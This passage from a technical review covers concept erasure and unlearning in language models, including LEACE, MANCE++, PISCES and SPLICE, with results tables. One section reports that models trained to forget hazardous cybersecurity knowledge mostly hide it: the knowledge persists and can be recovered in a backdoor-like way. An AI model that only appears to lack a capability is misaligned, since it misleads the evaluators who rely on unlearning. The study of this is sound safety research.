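| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
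| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES has the best score in every column, but not always by a meaningful margin. On Llama, it is practically tied with RMU on removal and on both kinds of damage, since the differences are less than one point and the error margins are up to about five. On Gemma, its lead over ELM in removal is also within the error, but it is more precise by the definition used here because it did far less damage. It kept 84% of the original accuracy on similar subjects, while ELM kept 54%.

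On Llama, PISCES differed most clearly from the other methods in how much accuracy returned after fine-tuning. It recovered 65% of the original accuracy, while the others recovered at least 93%. Most of the knowledge still came back with PISCES, so the edit had hidden much more than it destroyed. On Gemma, MEMIT did about as well as PISCES on this test (52.1% and 51.5%), but MEMIT had also cut the model's general knowledge score by over 40%, and a badly damaged model may be harder to repair.

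How well PISCES works depends on the SAE. It did best on concepts with their own clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. Across the eleven concepts, the better the chosen features matched the concept, the lower the model's remaining accuracy on it (a correlation of −0.72). Removing concepts that needed more features tended to damage general knowledge more (−0.64), probably because the reconstruction errors added up. PISCES also does not edit attention heads, which may store some knowledge too. Its labelling of features by their words is less reliable in early layers.

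None of the eleven concepts is an attribute like gender. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also draw this distinction, classing linear erasers separately as methods for removing attributes or biases. Baseball is a body of knowledge that can be tested with questions, while gender is a property of nearly every sentence about a person. If PISCES were used on the features that promote "she", the edited neurons would suppress that word after "sister" as well as after "nurse", unless the SAE had separate features for the two.

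## How complete each kind of removal is

Researchers mostly judge linear erasers by whether a probe can still detect the concept, and circuit edits by whether the model's behaviour still depends on the concept. Both can therefore look complete after removing different things.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

LEACE equalizes the averages of women's and men's vectors, but not their spread. Suppose that along some direction, half the texts have values that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other half have values that follow one with mean 0 and variance 4. The two groups already have the same average, so linear guardedness holds and LEACE would not change the values. Yet a text with a value of 5 almost certainly belongs to the group with variance 4.

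The best rule picks whichever group makes the value more likely. The two curves cross where

exp(−x²/2) = ½ exp(−x²/8)

which gives x² = (8/3) ln 2, or x ≈ ±1.36. Guessing "narrow" between those points and "wide" outside them is right for 83% of the narrow group and 50% of the wide group, or 66% overall.

A linear classifier can place only one cut-off on the line. The best cut-off is 1.36, with everything above it labelled "wide" and everything below it "narrow". This correctly classifies 91% of the narrow group and 25% of the wide group, or 58% overall. That is better than guessing, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about loss, not accuracy.

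The leak grows quickly with the number of directions. With ten independent directions like this one, a rule based on the sum of the squared values is right about 93% of the time, even though the averages are still equal. A simple network can exploit the difference, since an MLP can compute the distance from zero, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), with two neurons.

### Erasers for nonlinear probes

One response is to add nonlinear features to the vector, such as the square of each entry, and run a linear eraser on the longer vector. Kernel methods do this with a very long, often infinite, list of features. In the example, x² averages 1 for the narrow group and 4 for the wide one, so a linear eraser applied to x² would have a difference to remove.

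Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features. A probe that applies another nonlinear function to them may still find the concept. On Bias in Bios, the best earlier method they tested left gender predictable at 14 percentage points above chance in a BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, and 8 points above in a frozen BERT. They did not include LEACE in this comparison.

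Their own method, Obliviator, aims for statistical independence, which would mean that no function of the vector carries any information about gender. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), estimated from n texts as

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

K is a table of similarities between every pair of vectors, L is the same kind of table for the gender labels, and H subtracts the averages. The score is high when two texts of the same gender tend to have more similar vectors than two texts of different genders. For suitable measures of similarity, the true score is zero only if the vectors and the labels are independent.

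Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to transform the vectors so that their HSIC with gender falls, while their HSIC with the original vectors stays high. If profession labels are available, it also tries to keep the HSIC with those high.
2. Look for functions of the new vectors that have no covariance with gender but share as much as possible with the original vectors and the professions. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

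Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to remove gender from BERT, GPT-2, a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model until the most accurate of several nonlinear probes was close to chance. Profession accuracy fell as gender was removed, though only mildly for DeepSeek when Obliviator had the profession labels. They suggest that the drop reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two.

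That can only be part of the explanation, because profession is itself a clue to gender. In the earlier example, where 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are professors, anyone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender with 80% accuracy. Real biographies are less lopsided, but as long as some occupations have many more women than men, no eraser can both preserve profession perfectly and make gender independent of the vectors.

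Independence would be a much stronger property than linear guardedness. But Obliviator minimises a sample estimate of dependence, so the evidence that it worked is still probe scores.

### MANCE

Obliviator's output may have a different length from the original vector. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) note in *MANCE* that this prevents anyone from simply putting the result back into the language model. Their method keeps the length the same and also restricts where each vector can move.

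The restriction comes from the hypothesis that the vectors a model produces for natural text lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Cities similarly lie near the surface of the Earth rather than throughout its volume. Avitan and colleagues propose that an edit that moves along the manifold will damage other information less than one that leaves it.

The strongest version of the method, MANCE++, works as follows:

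1. Apply LEACE, which equalises the group averages.
2. Delete the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most. This deals with cases like the narrow and wide groups.
3. Train a nonlinear probe to predict gender from the edited vectors. For each vector, compute the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
4. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, with more weight on directions of greater variation.
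5. Move the vector along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds.

If u is the direction from step 4, scaled to length 1, the move in step 5 is

x ← x − λ(x · u)u

With λ = 1, this would delete the component along u, as an ordinary projection does. But λ averaged about 29 in the language experiments, which turns a component of 1 into −28. A typical step therefore pushes the component well past zero, and the limit on distance determines how far.

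Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. They took vectors from halfway through each network, using 12,000 texts from Bias in Bios. To compare methods fairly, they limited how far profession accuracy could fall. With a limit of 5 percentage points, for example, they considered only rounds within that limit and reported the one where a new nonlinear probe came closest to chance at predicting gender. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.9% of the time. The table shows the probe's accuracy for five of the models, with the 5-point limit applied to Obliviator and MANCE++.

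| Model | LEACE | LEACE and step 2 | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.9% | 68.4% | 60.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.2% | 78.8% | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.7% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.9% | 79.4% | 69.7% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.1% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 53.9% |

Over all 13 models, the probe's accuracy averaged 74.3% after LEACE, 68.7% after the first two steps of MANCE++, and 53.9% after the whole procedure. LEACE did better than its average on most of the Gemma models. With a 5-point budget, MANCE++ reduced gender to chance on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so on none. With a 1-point budget, MANCE++ did so on 3 models and Obliviator on none, and MANCE++ left gender 21.5 points above chance on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

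Avitan and colleagues also erased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For this concept, the first two steps were enough to lower the average probe score to 56.3%, where chance is 56.0%. LEACE can therefore leave behind little more than a difference in variance, as in the example, but for gender it usually leaves something more complicated.

The results for Obliviator are compatible with those of Akbari and colleagues, who let it run until gender was unreadable, however much profession accuracy fell. But *MANCE* is inconsistent about how often Obliviator stayed within the 1-point budget. The figure is 13 of the 39 combinations of model and concept in one table and all 39 in another.

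The profession results also give reason to doubt that MANCE++ removed gender as completely as the gender scores suggest. With a 5-point budget, profession accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. If a probe can still distinguish nurses from surgeons nearly as well as before, a probe should also be able to predict gender better than chance from profession alone. A gender score of exactly chance therefore suggests that the gender probe missed some of the remaining gender information.

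The figures for Gemma-3-12B show that this probe can miss gender. It scored 53.9%, exactly chance, after LEACE, but 60.6% after Avitan and colleagues deleted further directions from the same vectors. Deleting directions cannot add information, so gender must have been readable after LEACE too. The probe was small and trained for at most 200 steps. Avitan and colleagues also used the same test data to choose the best round and report the result, so a method with 60 rounds had many chances to benefit from a failed probe.

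The result for LEACE still holds. A probe that predicts gender with 88.9% accuracy shows that gender information is present, and a better probe could only raise that figure.

The evidence for the manifold itself is weaker. Avitan and colleagues tested a version that ignored the manifold, and it left 6 to 10 points of readability across the three concepts they tried, compared with at most 1.6 for MANCE++. But that version also dropped the limit on distance and used the same λ for every vector, so the limit may account for some of the difference.

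### What GPT-2 does with gender it should not have

These probe scores don't show whether a language model would use the gender information that remains. A researcher tested this informally on a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using simple sentences about men and women. The researcher deleted one direction from the vectors between layers 23 and 24 by moving every vector to the median position along that direction. The test compared the direction of an ordinary linear classifier, which is equivalent to a single round of INLP, with the direction that RLACE found.

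Deleting the INLP direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 95% to 90%, and deleting the RLACE direction lowered it to about 50%. The next table shows how strongly GPT-2 preferred the expected pronoun, based on the ratio of its probabilities for "he" and "she". A score of 0 means no preference, 1 is the maximum, and a negative score means the preference has reversed.

| Edit | INLP direction | RLACE direction |
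|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Delete the direction | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Reverse it | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Double it | 0.90 | 0.83 |

After the RLACE deletion, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance, but GPT-2 kept 84% of its preference. The later layers receive all their information about the text through the vectors at this point, so the remaining preference must have come from traces of gender that the classifier did not detect.

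Reversing the direction had a much larger effect than deleting it. If the preference changed in proportion to the edit, deletion would have lowered it from 0.87 to 0.29, halfway to the −0.29 that reversal produced, but it only fell to 0.73. This may be because the later layers use other cues when this one is missing, but this one overrides the others when they conflict.

These numbers come from one edit at one layer, measured on the same sentences the researcher used to find the directions. General damage to the model may also explain some of the change, since deleting the RLACE direction in another model, GPT-Neo-125M, harmed predictions on every topic. Even so, the experiment is a clear reason not to treat chance-level accuracy for a linear classifier as evidence that a model has stopped using gender.

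### What remains after a circuit edit

A circuit edit can fail in the opposite way, by stopping a behaviour without making the concept harder for a probe to read. Ablating attention heads and MLPs leaves each token's starting vector in the residual stream, so a probe can probably still read gender at the word "she" no matter how many heads are switched off.

The circuit-editing experiments on gender measured behaviour, so they don't establish how completely gender was removed. The scores for SHIFT, for instance, show what information the profession classifier used, but not whether a new probe could still have detected gender.

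The behaviour itself can also persist if the edit misses another path to it, and sometimes several paths are active at once. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that the neurons on those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. If gender works similarly, a search that stops at the strongest path will leave weaker ones intact, and together those may be enough to make "she" more likely than "he".

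Backup components are harder to find because they do little until something else fails. Suppose head A adds 3 to the preference for "she", and a later head B adds 3 only when A's signal is missing from the residual stream. Switching off either head alone leaves the preference unchanged, because B makes up for the loss of A and adds nothing while A is working. A search that switches off one head at a time would therefore discard both.

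Edge patching would do better in this case. Blocking only the link from A to the output lowers the preference by 3, since B still receives A's signal and stays idle. But if the researcher then deletes head A, B becomes active and the preference returns. An edit used to find a circuit can therefore have a different effect from the edit used to remove it, even when both target the same head.

One way to look for backups is to run the circuit search again on the edited model, remove whatever it finds, and repeat until the behaviour is gone. INLP uses the same loop, and both risk deleting much more than necessary. The experiment with names like Alice and Bob suggests that repeated searches would also find only the routes that matter for the prompts they use.

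### Models that still rank the right answer first

Removal of factual knowledge is complete when the model no longer has the information, and a wrong answer is weak evidence of that. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested publicly available models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, using WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject.

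The usual score counts how often a model picks the right letter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a second measure, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Some of the models picked the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options. But 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before the training. Clues in the wording of the answers could explain some of these results, but probably not so many.

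Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, in which certain text changes the model's behaviour. Here, text about cybersecurity disrupted its processing. In several models, intervening on the internal activity restored some of the suppressed answers. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap between hiding knowledge and removing it, which appeared when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

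Shone and Dunlap's study covers hazardous knowledge and methods that train a model to forget, so it does not show how often a circuit edit for gender would fail. It is still relevant to interpreting the results of knowledge edits such as PISCES. An edit that makes words about baseball less likely could cause wrong answers while leaving much of the information in the model, which would fit with how much of it came back after fine-tuning.

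### Proof and measurement

A probe can prove that a concept is still readable, but it can't prove that the concept is gone, because a different probe, or the same one trained differently, might still find it. The theorem behind LEACE rules this out for linear probes because it covers every linear predictor. It does not cover GPT-2's later layers, which are not linear.

Circuit editing has no comparable theorem. The closest equivalent would be to cut every path from a word to the output, so that the output could no longer depend on that word. In "The nurse said that", this would mean cutting every path from "nurse" to the last position. The model would certainly stop using the stereotype, but it would also lose everything else the word conveys, including that the speaker probably works in a hospital. To cut more selectively, a researcher has to judge which paths carry gender, and the only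 evidence for that comes from the prompts they chose to test.

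## What else the model loses

If a model represents two concepts along directions at right angles, a projection can delete one without changing the other. The smaller the angle between them, the more of the other concept the projection also removes.

### Two concepts along nearly the same line

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri give an exact lower limit for this cost in *Hidden not Deleted*. Let u and v be directions of length 1 for concepts A and B, and let r be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if the directions coincide. Part of u lies along v, and the rest lies along some direction s at right angles to v:

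u = r·v + √(1 − r²)·s

A linear map P that deletes B and keeps A must satisfy Pv = 0 and Pu = u. Applying P to both sides of the equation gives

Ps = u / √(1 − r²)

Since s and u both have length 1, P stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.25 at r = 0.6 and about 7.1 at r = 0.99. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), P must send (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. If u and v point in the same or opposite directions, no such map exists, because deleting one deletes the other.

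Stretching does harm because it also enlarges anything else the model stores along s. An orthogonal projection never stretches a vector, but it damages A by shortening A's direction to 80% of its length at r = 0.6 and to 14% at r = 0.99. Compromises between the two don't help much when the directions are very close. At r = 0.99, an edit that deletes B completely and stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2 must still move u by at least 72% of its length.

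For a linear eraser, the direction to delete is σ, the covariance between the vectors and the concept's label. An association in the data can pull σ towards another concept, even if the model represents the two separately. Take a dataset of nurses and professors. He and colleagues split σ into two parts:

σ = (covariance with gender within each profession, averaged) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of nurses, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of women among nurses and professors, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two professions' average vectors. The last term points along the line between these averages, so if most nurses are women and most professors are men, deleting σ also deletes some information about profession.

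Holstege and colleagues measured this loss in a BERT model they had trained to recognise professors. In their most lopsided dataset, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. LEACE left 7% of the covariance between the vectors and the profession (measured by squared length), and SAL left 0.1%.

How much such a loss matters depends on which model uses the vectors afterwards. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from vectors of chest X-rays, then trained classifiers on the vectors to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a tube. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Erasure lowered the score of a linear classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a small neural network only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information remained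 in a form that linear classifiers could not use. The layers of a language model are also nonlinear, but nobody retrains them after the edit, so a language model may lose more than the small network did.

### Silencing the output instead

Another option is to leave the vectors alone and change only the part of the network that outputs B. Samanta and colleagues compared the two approaches in small autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input after compressing it, in this case from 16 features to four numbers. Each feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1.

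They placed A and B in opposite directions on one line, so no linear map can delete one and keep the other. The network can still output them separately because it computes each output as a weighted sum plus a constant, called a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. An input containing A raises the result for A and makes the result for B negative, so B's output is zero.

The table gives averages over 30 such networks. "Detection of B" is the AUROC of B's output, and the last two columns give the mean squared error.

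| Edit | Detection of B | Error on A | Error on all outputs except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to stay low | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

LEACE more than doubled the error on A. This made A's output useless, no better than always reporting that A is absent, which would give an error of about 0.041. Training B's output to stay low did not harm A, but it could not have, because the encoder was frozen and each output has its own weights.

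The suppressed information was easy to recover. When Samanta and colleagues restored only B's old bias, detection rose from 0.504 to 0.820. Suppose B's weighted sum is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. A bias of −0.8 makes both negative, so the output is always zero. With a bias of −0.2, the output is 0.4 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, so the two cases differ again.

The recovery was only partial. In a larger set of 100 networks, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a threshold set for about 1% false alarms. Removing the minus sign from negative scores made B's output much larger but lowered its AUROC to 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the inputs that pushed B's score furthest below zero were those containing A. A larger output is therefore evidence of recovery only if it is larger specifically when the concept is present.

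These results suggest a trade-off between removing B and keeping A. Editing shared vectors can make B unreadable but also damage A. Circuit edits to late components resemble edits near the output, which can preserve A but leave B in the vectors.

The trade-off weakened when Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train as well. The vector that carried B shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and the error on the other outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. B's vector shrank almost as much when they trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, but it did not shrink at all when they kept B out of the inputs. B was statistically unrelated to the other features, so it only interfered with their outputs, and training reduced that interference. A flexible nonlinear probe could still detect B with an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93, although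 adding a little noise to the vectors reduced this to chance.

These results may not carry over to language models, for several reasons. Samanta and colleagues chose the opposite directions themselves. When they let networks learn their own directions, A and B were nearly opposite in only 13 of 240 runs, and in 116 of 240 when they stopped A and B from appearing together. In another 30 networks with learned directions, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. In networks with an extra layer and the original opposite directions, restoring the bias raised detection from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. A language model has dozens of layers, and gender is related to much of what it predicts.

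Unlike a language model, the autoencoder also has a separate output for each feature. In a language model, "sister" and "nurse" both raise the probability of "she". Suppressing that output would affect both, so an edit meant to affect only one has to act where the model still treats the two words differently.

### Do facts and stereotypes share a circuit?

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to find out how far language models separate factual from stereotypical gender. Each prompt combines a cue with something to predict. Either can be a pronoun, an explicit statement of gender, a name, a factual term such as "sister" or a stereotyped one such as "nurse". The stereotypes come from 40 occupations and 62 adjectives. The full dataset has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992.

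They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. They then measured cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour on one kind of prompt that a circuit found with another kind reproduces. These are their results for Llama when they swapped the factual and stereotypical circuits:

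| Prompts | Own circuit | The other circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after a factual term | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Pronoun after a stereotyped term | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gender of a factual term | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gender of a stereotyped term | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The stereotype circuits handled factual prompts about as well as the factual circuits did, and the factual circuits recovered most of the stereotyped behaviour. Veloso and Schütze conclude that the two are "severely entangled".

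Veloso and Schütze's choice of corrupted prompts may have made the circuits look more alike than they are. To corrupt a stereotyped prompt, they replaced the subject with an explicitly gendered word of the opposite gender, so the search for a stereotype circuit also picked up edges that respond to words like "woman". The circuits also overlapped only partly. For pronouns, the stereotype and factual-term circuits had 46% of their combined edges in common, compared with 67% for the circuits for factual terms and explicit statements of gender.

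### What happens when the neurons go

Ablation gives stronger evidence, since it shows what the model can no longer do. Veloso and Schütze ranked MLP neurons by averaging slopes the same way EAP-IG does for edges. They then zeroed the highest-ranking neurons for prompts like "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:".

They then compared three answers to each test prompt. For a pronoun after "nurse", the expected answer is "she", the opposite is "he" and the neutral one is "they". The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares among the three answers rather than the model's raw probabilities.

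| Model | Neurons ablated | Stereotyped: expected | Stereotyped: opposite | Stereotyped: neutral | Factual: expected | Factual: opposite | Factual: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama | 10 | 63.6 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama | 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Olmo | 0 | 63.7 | 26.6 | 9.7 | 90.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
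| Olmo | 10 | 56.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 85.5 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Olmo | 50 | 56.3 | 31.1 | 12.6 | 82.8 | 13.5 | 3.7 |

Ablating 50 neurons in Llama weakened facts more than stereotypes by one measure, the ratio of the factual or stereotyped answer's average share to that of the opposite gender. This ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5 for factual prompts and from 2.3 to 2.0 for stereotyped ones. The edit still looks somewhat selective by the drop in the answers themselves, since stereotyped answers lost more than factual ones, but nearly all of the drop in stereotyped answers went to the neutral answer.

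Results on a second benchmark, DiFair, suggest that the model's gender distinctions weakened in general. Some of the benchmark's sentences give no clue to gender, while others specify it. The gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words shrank by about two thirds in both groups, from 6.5 to 2.2 percentage points in the first and from 45.6 to 15.3 in the second.

Ablation also affected grammar. Veloso and Schütze ablated just five neurons in Olmo and examined its ten most likely next tokens for each of a set of pronoun prompts. Across the prompts, the number of personal pronouns among these tokens fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs, which do not fit there, rose from 232 to 344.

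Ablating only the neurons that appear in the stereotyped set alone could limit this damage, but it did not reduce stereotyping when Veloso and Schütze tried it with 50 such neurons in Llama. The share of stereotyped answers went from 67.7% to 68.0%, and factual answers barely changed either. Most of the neurons that had an effect were shared between factual and stereotyped gender. For instance, one neuron in Olmo's last layer affects the words "she", "her", "herself" and "woman", and it ranked highly for pronouns after names, factual terms and stereotyped terms.

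Factual and stereotypical gender may still be separable. Llama was much more confident in the factual answers before any edit, so it must process the two kinds of cue differently somewhere. An edit to earlier components might exploit that difference. The experiments cover only English prompts built from simple templates, in two fairly small models.

### Why bias benchmarks miss the loss

A benchmark made up only of stereotypes can't show whether a model has stopped stereotyping or is losing basic information about gender. StereoSet, for example, offers a stereotyped ending, an anti-stereotyped ending and an unrelated one, but doesn't test whether the model still identifies a sister as female. After Veloso and Schütze ablated 50 neurons in Llama, the share of stereotyped endings fell from 65.3% to 62.6% and the share of anti-stereotyped endings rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. These changes are not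 statistically significant, but larger changes in the same directions would count as success.

The unrelated ending shows whether the model has started to prefer nonsense, but it doesn't detect errors such as using "he" for a sister. To detect those, a benchmark needs sentences where only one gender is correct, as in GKnow and DiFair. Chintam and colleagues ran a narrower check of this kind, using reflexive pronouns.

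### Edits that specify what to keep

Several methods try to protect factual gender explicitly. The simplest is to exempt factually gendered words from debiasing. According to Veloso and Schütze, Zhao and colleagues did this for word vectors in 2018.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil's *Dual Debiasing* (2025) aims to remove stereotypes and keep factual gender in language models and translation. Holstege and colleagues class it among methods that apply projections to a model's weights instead of its activations. If a layer adds Wh to the residual stream, replacing W with PW, where P is a projection, deletes a direction from everything that layer adds. But other layers can still add components along that direction. The geometry is the same as for activations, so if P deletes one direction and preserves another, the limit of 1/√(1 − r²) still applies.

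SPLICE, Holstege and colleagues' extension of LEACE, requires a label for the information to keep. Later work, including *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), calls it SPLINCE. If τ is the covariance between the vectors and that label, SPLICE makes the smallest change that satisfies

Pσ = 0 and Pτ = τ

These conditions have the same form as Pv = 0 and Pu = u, so the limit on stretching applies here too, with r as the cosine between σ and τ. In the earlier toy case with two numbers per vector, σ was (1, 0). Suppose τ is (1, 1). The only map that satisfies both conditions turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). LEACE produced (x₂/2, x₂), which reduces τ to (0.5, 1). SPLICE leaves τ unchanged, but its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

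Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on factual and stereotypical gender in three Llama models. Their data has two ratings for each of 320 professions, one for how male it is by stereotype and one for how male it is by meaning. For example, "plumber" has a high stereotype rating, and "waitress" has a low factual rating. They fitted erasers to the last-layer vectors for 219 of the professions. They used the rest to test how the ratings affected the models' choice between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The plumber wanted that". The table shows how much a one-point rise in each rating multiplies the odds of "he", so a value of 1 means no effect.

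| Model | Eraser | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
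| Llama 3 8B | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed nearly all of the stereotype's effect, and SPLICE kept the most factual gender in every model. But after SPLICE, the effect of factual gender grew by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third on the odds scale in Llama 3, although Holstege and colleagues describe it as increased or preserved.

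The increase and the stereotype values below 1 may have the same cause. Professions that are male by definition probably tend to have male stereotypes too. If so, an eraser has to offset their effect by pushing stereotypically male professions slightly towards "she", so that the overall covariance between "he" and the stereotype is zero. That push also lowers the covariance with factual gender, so the factual effect has to be stronger to keep that covariance unchanged. He and colleagues describe a similar compensation in their argument about nurses and professors.

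The fall in Llama 3 may be due to too little data. Holstege and colleagues fitted their erasers to 2,409 prompts, but Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, an eraser can satisfy its conditions on the training professions but not on new ones.

SPLICE is also less reliable when applied to several layers. In Llama 2 7B, the factual effect was 37.9 when the last three layers were edited, 15.1 for the last five and 78.2 for the last nine. On WinoBias, accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues edited more layers. They suggest this may be because SPLICE had to preserve directions for 40 professions at once.

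Specifying what to keep does not always help. When Holstege and colleagues erased gender from the full Bias in Bios data, with all 28 professions and no retraining, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% with both LEACE and SPLICE. Gender and profession were less strongly associated in this data than in their two-group experiment. SPLICE also protects only what the label captures, so a model could keep its knowledge of waitresses and still get worse at arithmetic.

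### Comparing damage at equal removal

In Llama, the three erasers removed almost the same amount of stereotype, so a weaker edit does not explain why LEACE damaged factual gender less than SAL did.

Neuron ablation shows what can go wrong when edits remove different amounts. Veloso and Schütze tried both setting neurons to zero and setting them to their average values. The table shows how many percentage points the expected answer lost on each kind of prompt.

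| Model | Neurons | Replaced with | Stereotyped answer lost | Factual answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 | Zero | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama | 10 | Average | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama | 50 | Zero | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama | 50 | Average | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Olmo | 10 | Zero | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Olmo | 10 | Average | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Olmo | 50 | Zero | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Olmo | 50 | Average | 13.9 | 32.5 |

Replacing ten Llama neurons with their averages does the least damage in the last column, but it also removes hardly any of the stereotype, so damage alone is not enough to choose an edit. The two zero ablations in Olmo can be compared fairly because both removed 7.4 points. Ablating ten neurons was more precise than ablating fifty, because ablating the other forty lowered factual accuracy by 2.7 points and removed no more of the stereotype.

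Dividing damage by removal doesn't make weak and strong edits comparable, because the damage per point removed can rise as an edit gets stronger. In Llama, setting the first ten neurons to zero lost about 0.3 factual points for each stereotyped point removed. Setting the next forty to zero lost about 0.6. A weak edit would therefore have a better ratio than a strong one even if both used the same method.

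A fair test adjusts the strength of each edit until all remove the same amount of the concept, then compares the damage. It can also set a limit on damage, as Avitan and colleagues did for MANCE++, and compare how much each edit removes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results on Llama allow a fair comparison of PISCES with RMU, but not with AlphaEdit, which removed much less.

The ablation and SPLICE studies nearly allow such a test between a localized edit and a linear eraser. Both used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family, and GKnow includes the eleven sentence openings that Holstege and colleagues used. Taking logarithms of the odds allows a rough comparison. In Llama 3, LEACE eliminated the stereotype's effect and reduced the factual effect by 31%, while SPLICE reduced the factual effect by 12%. Ablating 50 neurons reduced the log ratio of the expected to the opposite answer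 by 20% for stereotypes and 27% for facts.

On these figures the linear erasers look much more precise, but the comparison favours them. They used ratings of both kinds of gender for every training profession, while Veloso and Schütze chose neurons using only stereotyped prompts. Those prompts asked for a person's gender, while many test prompts asked for a pronoun. The erasers also acted on the last layer, where the model's preference for "he" over "she" is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so removing the linear association almost guarantees the result. A proper test would give both methods the same labels, score them on the same prompts, and measure general ability as well.

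## Whether the concept returns after fine-tuning

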